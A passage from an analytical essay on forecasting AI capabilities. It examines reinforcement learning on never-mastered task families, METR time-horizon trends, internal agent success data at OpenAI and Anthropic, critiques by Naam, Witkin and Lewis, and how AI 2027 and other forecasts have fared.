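| Both, plus 100 worked combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 worked combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models in the second row carried out each operation almost perfectly in isolation, but only Gemma learned anything from training. It could learn because it already had a tiny chance of success. Before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts each, a success rate of about one in 20,000 if it solved each of the six only once. This chance was not visible in Gemma's results on the 150 test problems, where it had failed all 9,600 attempts before training.

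A model's failure on test problems doesn't show whether training will work, and neither does its mastery of the component skills. Qu's results also help explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. When a model often produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable. When it produces them rarely, training can turn them into what is, for practical purposes, a new ability, but if it never produces them, there is nothing to reward.

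*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) supports the more pessimistic view. When a model had learned only one-step tasks, its success rate on two-step tasks remained at 1% or less after reinforcement learning, even with 64 attempts. When the model had first been trained on some two-step examples, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points with 64 attempts but gave no advantage with 512.

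### When transfer appeared

The successful cases usually had a bridge between what the model could do and what it had to learn, such as a related task family. In another Manufactoria experiment, Qwen3-4B practised three basic families and then one of two intermediate families before moving on to HAS. When the intermediate family required matching patterns in the tape, as HAS does, the model went on to master HAS almost completely. When it required reading the colours as binary numbers, which was about equally hard, the model's success on HAS stayed low. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in OMEGA. When they replaced one of two well-matched training skills with a neighbouring one, gains on the combined problem shrank, and replacing both often eliminated them.

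Solutions from a stronger model can also help a model learn to solve problems that it previously could not. Cai and colleagues worked with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. However, a family that no model has mastered has no AI teacher, so people would have to supply the examples or a program would have to generate them.

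Earlier exposure to a method also matters. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. Some problems required finding the result of a series of steps, and others required finding the starting number. The researchers taught one version of the model to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to do both. All three got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the version taught both methods passed 95%. That version had learned which method suited which problem, but neither of the others learned the method it had not been taught.

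Exposure does not have to include the exact solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a model of the same size learning a number puzzle. The researchers removed every practice puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer variant of it, but the model still learned to use these forms. Before training, it could already write such expressions but almost never applied them to the right puzzles.

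Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data from the start of pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were hard but still within the model's ability. With total compute held fixed, adding a mid-training stage before reinforcement learning raised results on hard, unfamiliar tasks by 10.8%.

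No experiment here produced reliable transfer to problems that needed a method the model had neither seen nor come close to using. Direct practice with partial credit can sometimes enable a model to solve such problems, as in the HAS result, but it can also fail, as with PREPEND.

### From small models to frontier models

The percentages in these experiments are a poor guide to today's best models, which are far larger and have been trained on far more kinds of task. A larger model is likely to succeed occasionally on more families, so reinforcement learning can start to improve it on more of them. In 2025, for example, GPT-5 solved a fair number of medium-difficulty Manufactoria puzzles, on which three other models scored near zero. None of the four could solve the hardest families.

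*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the experiment closest to frontier scale, applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters. It describes an early "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, and a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different stages of training. The model also learned from fewer examples and reached a higher level of performance than one with 104 billion parameters. But the tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the gains spread to other task families.

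The need for some reward should apply to models of any size. Developers of frontier models can run more attempts, and a hundred times as many attempts lets training start from a success rate a hundred times lower. Running more attempts helps much less when the tasks are long. If each attempt took 42.6 hours, the median length of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, Gemma's starting rate of one success in 20,000 would mean about 97 years of running time per success. Training on very long tasks therefore needs a higher starting success rate, shorter tasks that teach the same skills, or partial credit.

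Partial credit is easiest to give in programming, where a developer can count the tests that a program passes. Such tests are rare for open-ended work, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains on open-ended work levelled off when an automatic checker supplied the reward. Developers may therefore be able to train models on many never-mastered software families well before they can do so for other work. The software horizon would then lengthen while models still had no successes on never-mastered families outside software.

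## Research work and tasks that need judgment

AI research combines work that a program can check, such as making training code run faster, with work that needs judgment, such as choosing what to study and deciding whether a result matters. The same models do both kinds of work in the same companies, so research is a good place to see whether success on the first kind carries over to the second.

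### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new tests of what AI can do, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

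The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the count of zero useful designs. The most likely explanation is that METR's bar is lower than usefulness, so a design can pass even if METR wouldn't adopt it. If so, models' ratings have improved on a task family they have never mastered, while the number of full successes has stayed at zero. The zero count also doesn't show how far models are from human performance, which depends on how often a human researcher's proposals would be useful under the same conditions.

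METR had used related tests earlier in the autumn. METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments on conceptual questions. No program can prove that a rating is correct, so the test depends on the raters' judgment. It also covers only part of research judgment, since a model might recognise a good argument without being able to produce one. In evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also used a task called Sunlight, in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report.

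In June, METR found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some of METR's hardest software tasks but prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task in the same evaluation. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

In September METR tested a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release. METR (2026) called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 [an earlier Anthropic model] on verifiable tasks". The main evidence came from a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

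METR later had access to much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

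An acceleration of this size doesn't require AI to have good research judgment. Suppose researchers spend half their time on work that agents can do and half on work that needs judgment. If agents did the first half instantly and contributed nothing to the second, research would go twice as fast.

A biology exercise shows that a model can do more work than its predecessor while its judgment remains weak. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account. Teams of experts had 16 hours to work on a problem with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Opus 5.5. Yet no report from this or earlier rounds scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", as in previous models. For example,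 Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Because people and the model worked together, these results don't measure what the model can do alone.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real work that the company's researchers handed to AI agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated how often agents completed them without anyone stepping in.

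| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

In both groups, the odds of success grew about as much in seven months as they do in a year on METR's software tasks, which is about 3.2-fold. Better models may not explain all of this growth, because the mix of tasks also changed. If researchers had stopped delegating a third of the shorter tasks, all of which agents had failed, the success rate on shorter tasks would have risen from 23% to 34% with no improvement in the models. Adding easier tasks would have a similar effect. Agents' running time grew elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so the mix could have changed a lot.

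The agents' success rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If both kinds of task took people three hours and had the slope implied by the October column, about 0.46 per doubling of human time, the agents' horizon would be about 22 hours for monitoring and 34 minutes for the serving code. The true gap could be smaller or larger, because the tasks probably differ in length and the slopes may differ too. Still, a single horizon for OpenAI's agents would be far too long for some of the company's engineering work and far too short for other parts.

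Even this spread will include few task families that AI has never mastered, because researchers are unlikely to delegate work that they expect an agent to fail. The interviews are more relevant to the question. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", as The Rundown AI reports. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Those insights may be an early success at the kind of judgment that agents had lacked, although the researchers describe Codex as helping, not working alone.

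### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to challenge forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

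The horizon lengths follow from another of Naam's comparisons. He put the frontier horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours for 80% success, which he called 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the horizons behind the ratios of 33 and 41 must both be between six and seven hours. The smaller ratios are the fairer test because they compare estimates for the same models, while the larger ones compare the best model anywhere with the models each company reported on.

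OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough check. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates, with the groups' task lengths set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons.

| Chance of success | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16 minutes for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The slow growth of the 80% horizon also fits his claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But in the same data, the 50% horizon has a doubling time not much longer than METR's 131 days. Success rose faster on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and lengthened the 50% horizon much more than the 80% horizon.

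The growth rate at 80% is also fragile, because tasks of two to eight hours provide little information about tasks of 15 minutes. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been about 6 minutes in March and would have nearly tripled by October. A claim that real-world progress is slow shouldn't rest on the 80% horizon alone.

Naam's METR horizons are estimates too. Epoch's index predicted horizons well among models that METR had measured. But if the slope is 0.42, an 80% horizon of more than six hours implies a 50% horizon of about 65 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's suite can measure reliably. Naam is therefore comparing the companies' data with an extrapolation. That is a fair test of forecasts that use the same extrapolation, but it doesn't show that METR measured anything wrongly.

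### Tasks, success and human time

The two sets of tasks differ in ways that should make internal work harder. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas a researcher's request may depend on months of conversations and a large private codebase. In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues found that success fell by about 8 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. At that rate, a model that solves 80% of tasks with the average messiness score of 3.2 would be expected to solve only about a third of equally long tasks with a score of 9, the bottom of their range for writing a good research paper. The study therefore gives reason to expect a large gap between METR's suite and real research, although none of the tasks in the suite was that messy.

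Delegated work can also include tasks that nobody could complete, because the request was mistaken or the experiment could not work. Naam lists this among the objections he answers. Impossible tasks shorten the horizon most at high success rates. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.42, this cuts its 80% horizon to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, so its horizons are less affected.

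The definitions of success differ as well. METR's code scores the finished result, while OpenAI's headline figure counts only tasks that an agent finishes without human help. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, found that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. If that share still held in October, agents would have completed 35% of these tasks alone, and more than 70% when tasks completed with human help are included. METR's models also get no help, but they start with complete instructions. At OpenAI, a person may step in to supply something missing from the original request, so an intervention may reflect a weakness in the request as much as in the agent.

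The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If OpenAI did the same in October and 30% of the shorter tasks had uncertain outcomes, a success rate of 46% among the rest would mean that agents completed between 32% and 62% of all the shorter tasks. Outcomes are probably uncertain most often in work that is hard to check, which is the work whose success rate matters most here.

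A scoring program can also accept work that a researcher would reject. METR reports that models' performance "drops substantially" when people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In this respect, the internal data may better indicate what an agent is worth to an employer.

Differences in how human time is measured may be the largest cause of the gap. METR mostly times contractors who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long the work would take a person who is probably a researcher already familiar with the code. If insiders were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers on METR's suite, as they were on METR's own repository, Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to between 2 and 7 for OpenAI, and from 41 to between 2 and 8 for Google. The right correction is probably smaller, because METR designs its suite to need little background knowledge, which would reduce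 insiders' advantage.

A mismatch in human time and a modest share of impossible tasks could together explain all of Naam's gap, or only a small part of it. OpenAI could find out by having its agents repeat a random sample of internal tasks several times and by timing both insiders and outsiders on the same tasks. Until someone does this, the comparison is strong evidence against reading a METR horizon as hours of a company researcher's work, an interpretation METR itself advises against. It is much weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving.

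### Witkin's case against the chart

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Naam and argues that METR's chart supports no meaningful conclusions. Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. In the original study, no model solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, since the messier tasks are closer to real engineering.

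Another objection is that models could have memorised some of the answers from their training data. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the task families in the original suite to METR's own ratings of this risk and found that 21 had public solutions or instructions. METR's later check on its private tasks reduces this worry for most models.

Witkin is most critical of how METR measured the time humans take. METR timed about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people it found through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so most had a financial reason to work slowly. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out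 how to submit an answer.

Uniform errors in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Witkin argues that the errors are probably uneven, because specialists would save a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR's contractors match specialists on a 15-minute task but take five times as long on an 8-hour one. A specialist would finish the longer task in 96 minutes. If the horizon rose from the shorter task to the longer one, it would grow 32-fold on METR's scale but only 6.4-fold in specialists' time, and a doubling time of four months would become seven and a half months. ErnestScribbler's robustness check doesn't rule out this kind of error.

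Even a correction that large would leave a trend of steady and rapid improvement. A reader commenting below the article similarly says that the chart clearly contains some information and that the useful question is how far it carries over to other work. The reader also asks critics to make specific predictions that researchers could test. Witkin's point about messy tasks is the most important one for judging how far the chart carries over. If models had reached 90% on the messier half while the headline horizon grew, the chart would be much better evidence about research work. Kwa and colleagues did find steady progress on messier tasks, but it started from a low level and was confined to METR's suite.

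### Whether weaker tasks catch up

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, according to Newsroom America. In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will depend more on the pace of human and organisational change than on capability.

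There is good reason to expect such a gap. Reinforcement learning requires successes to reward, and success in research is often vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

The main counterargument is that AI also improves at the tasks it is weaker at, only later. OpenAI's internal success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so it could be too high, but generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. Ratings of AI-designed evaluations also improved over the past year.

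The length of the delay depends on both the growth rate and the size of the gap. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. That is 22 months at METR's January doubling time, but about eight years at the 19-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's 80% horizons. If AI improves faster on the leading tasks than on the weaker ones, the gap widens even though AI is improving on both, so the reply and the "growing chasm" could both be right.

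Most of the evidence of catching up also comes from work that agents could already partly do in March. Evaluation design is closer to a never-mastered family. Moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" is progress, but nobody can calculate a growth rate from those ratings or use them to predict when METR's staff will find a design useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

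## Forecasts built on the time-horizon trend

When a task family has no growth rate of its own, forecasters often use the rate from the software trend, but estimates of that rate have changed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original study, gave a doubling time of about seven months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 135 days for that year. The latest figure is 3.6 months, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news article relaying The Information's report on METR's November update.

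| Published | Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | During 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | Latest models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the change comes from the tasks, since METR shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days when it revised its task suite.

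Kwa and colleagues extended the original trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and expected AI to reach it in 2030. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a one-month horizon is two doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months after the model's release in September 2026, AI would reach one month in spring 2027.

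Even a correct forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon does not show whether AI will be able to do work unlike METR's tasks by then. To predict when AI will do such work, a forecaster can decide how long a horizon it requires, or start from a benchmark and add time for whatever the benchmark leaves out.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried both in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined this as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but 30 times as fast, and that is cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers.

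Jurkovic and Lifland's simpler method extends the time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, and Lifland thought it would need 10 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but his figure includes a large allowance for the difference between that work and METR's tasks.

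They also considered growth that speeds up or slows down, with each doubling taking 10% less or more time than the one before. The table shows how long each kind of growth would take from March 2025, before their adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

| Growth | To a horizon of 1.5 months | To a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
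| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 6.0 years | 14.0 years |

The accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, so its forecast hardly depends on whether the required horizon is 1.5 months or 10 years.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, the source of the day-long research-engineering problems in METR's suite. Lifland and Jurkovic first used a fitted curve to estimate when AI would outscore about 95% of human attempts on five of its problems, and got 2026. They then listed what an AI system with that score might still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at 2024's pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. The median estimates follow.

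| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

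The medians add up to between 33 and 75 months, though the simulation shortens this total because it assumes that AI will increasingly speed up research. Listing the gaps separately is better than extending a single trend line because critics can dispute each estimate. But Lifland and Jurkovic had good data only for the horizon and for cost and speed.

The third row comes closest to a task family that AI has never mastered. Its estimate is based on how much RE-Bench scores fall when a model can't make several attempts and keep the best. This drop shows how models cope with less feedback on problems they can already partly solve, so it may be a poor guide to work that has never had a reliable check.

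The simulation also measures each gap in months of general progress, which assumes that general progress will eventually close it. Lifland was very unsure how long the gap in the third row would take to close, and his 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months. But the method assigns no probability to better models continuing to lack a skill.

### How the authors revised their forecasts

In May 2025 Lifland moved his median for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second. In December he and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error. In one example, the code calculated that AI progress would be 3.06 times as fast halfway to the superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median by about nine months. They then published a new simulation.

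The next large revision went the other way. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, their most bullish author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

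The main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

The new forecasts rely much less on time horizons. One extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gives late 2027. Another extrapolates staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. For a third, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027.

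In the median of those futures, AI's "research taste", or judgment about what is worth trying, already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the update by Kinniment and colleagues, in which METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. The simulation estimates research taste from the pace of progress, which could be high for other reasons, such as agents running far more experiments.

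According to a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), those other reasons would have to be powerful. Progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers, so researchers must work more than twice as fast to double its pace. Cotra estimates that doubling it takes a four- to ninefold speed-up at first, and perhaps a tenfold one now that the easier discoveries are gone. If agents did all other work instantly and gave no help with judgment, a fourfold speed-up would be possible only if judgment took up no more than a quarter of researchers' time, and a tenfold speed-up only if it took up no more than a tenth. Either judgment takes less time than many researchers would expect, or agents already help with it. The calculation assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and a different balance would change these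 limits a lot.

### How the forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest AI time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this slightly in case the recent acceleration was real.

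Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, which meant that more than half of the expected doublings had already happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" and raised it to over 100 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and growth was steady, the record passed 24 hours around midsummer, half a year earlier than the original forecast. The revised forecast may turn out too high, because going from 40 to 100 hours requires 1.3 more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take until early 2027.

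In 2025, by contrast, the mistakes had mostly been overestimates of progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. When tdo posted that result in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), readers compared it with *AI 2027*. One noted that the scenario put the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, at 85% by the end of August. The actual best score was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario came out.

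| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025: one-month horizon in 2030 | On course for 2027 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August | About 75% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve: 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | A little over an hour in February 2026 | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour horizon at the end of the year | About 40 hours by November | Too slow |
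| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI by November | 1.7-fold, on METR's estimate | Too slow |

Forecasters who expected growth to speed up were therefore too early in 2025, and those who gave weight to the older, slower trend were too late in 2026. Five forecasts, several by people who read one another's work, are too few to establish a general bias. The third and fourth rows also concern different success rates, and forecasts can be too slow for the 50% horizon but too fast for the 80% horizon.

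Some forecasts are hard to score because the test has too few difficult tasks. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used the relation between general capability scores and METR's horizons to predict a 16-hour horizon for Anthropic's Mythos model. The relation was very close among 14 recent models (R² = 0.977). But when METR published its measurement of an early version of Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

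Forecasts of the horizon up to a year ahead have typically been wrong by a factor of two to four, or several months of progress. There is no comparable record for task families that AI has never mastered, because hardly anyone has published dated forecasts about them. The nearest example is Cotra's forecast, also from January, of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development during 2026. In September, METR thought this was still beyond Claude Mythos 5.2. If the year ends without full automation, that will barely test the forecast, which implied a 90% chance of that outcome. The UK AI Security Institute was surprised by how soon AI broke into its Zero Energy network, but it had not published a predicted date.

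The record therefore suggests that horizons are easier to forecast than particular abilities, though it can't show by how much. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal data suggests that even an accurate horizon may be a poor guide to real research.

### Different curves through the same data

Moss objects that more than one growth curve fits METR's data. The horizon doubled about 16 times between 2019, when GPT-2's was 2 seconds, and September 2026, when it reached 40 hours. At least two curves give roughly that total. In the first, the horizon doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four months since. In the second, each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, and the latest took 3.6 months. A year from now, the second curve would be 1.7 times as high as the first, a difference that METR could easily miss. After three years, it would be nearly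 50 times as high.

METR replies that an exponential fitted its results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. It also rejects curves that level off, because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. But the data in that comparison end before most of the recent acceleration, so the comparison doesn't settle which curve to use now. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to errors in human time, but that doesn't settle it either, since the curve could still bend in the future.

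Moss's objection matters most for forecasts several years ahead. In his January note, Kwa accepts much the same point about the simulation that followed *AI 2027*. Changing the setting for how quickly doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing that setting. For a forecast about next year's models, uncertainty about whether a task family requires a skill the models lack will usually matter more.

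### Equal steps on the chart

Lewis (2026) raises another objection in *General capability*, arguing that no existing scale measures capability in equal units. A faster footballer is better, other things being equal, but football ability doesn't rise in proportion to speed. Similarly, a longer horizon is evidence that one AI model is better than another, but not of how much better.

The apparent size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6, which was more than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but less than a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 when measured in doublings. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty either.

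Lewis also questions whether the Epoch Capabilities Index independently confirms METR's trend. The index rises roughly linearly while horizons rise exponentially, but Lewis considers them essentially the same trend on different scales. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate current models from one another, so the acceleration that both measures show in 2024 could partly reflect how the tests were designed.

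A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by predicting dates and success rates instead of amounts of capability. The claim that a model will solve half of a given set of tasks by next December is clear however capability is measured. The time horizon can help with that prediction if it has consistently tracked success on similar tasks, even if nobody knows how much capability a doubling represents. This approach is weaker for task families that AI has never mastered. Calling such a family "three doublings away" assumes that a doubling measured on other tasks means the same thing there, and there are no successes to check that assumption against.

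### What a three-year horizon would mean

Kwa has doubts about very long horizons. Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI model with a three-year horizon might be able to complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or it might be able to do it alone. Kwa thinks there is no right answer as to which, because METR has no tasks that involve a conversation with a person. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model that needs half as much help may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

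Very long tasks may also be easier than their length suggests. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that several people can usefully split up a month-long software project, though not the debugging of one failed test. Such a project may amount to several shorter tasks plus the work of coordinating them. If so, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

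Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. So far this has been close to the time one person would need, because METR's tasks took people at most about 20 hours. If the two measures diverge, horizons based on one person's time could start to grow much faster even if the pace of underlying progress doesn't change. METR partly guards against this by excluding work that divides trivially into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. But this exclusion will leave little to measure if few long tasks are truly indivisible.

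Forecasters who extrapolate anyway mostly accept these limits. Lifland and Jurkovic added a note in December 2025 saying their forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable because the evidence was too thin to extrapolate conclusively. Kwa objects less to the trend than to what people infer from it about jobs and projects unlike METR's tasks.

### Forecasting a never-mastered family

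A forecaster can still use the trend for a task family that AI has never mastered, as one part of a longer calculation. It helps to first set a date and a definition of success that someone else could apply, such as METR's staff adopting one in ten of a model's evaluation designs by the end of 2027.

The time-horizon trend is relevant only if the time a task takes humans predicts AI success in related task families. If the log-odds of success fall by about 0.4 with each doubling of human time, as on METR's tasks, a longer horizon should bring noticeably more success. If they fall by less than 0.25, METR's minimum, it is better to extrapolate the success rates directly, as Mertens and colleagues do.

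Next, the forecaster should look for partial successes. Short versions of the task, separate tests of each skill, partial credit and hundreds of attempts can reveal progress that six pass-or-fail runs would miss. The models' rise to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design is one sign of such progress. A clear failure on a very short version suggests a missing skill.

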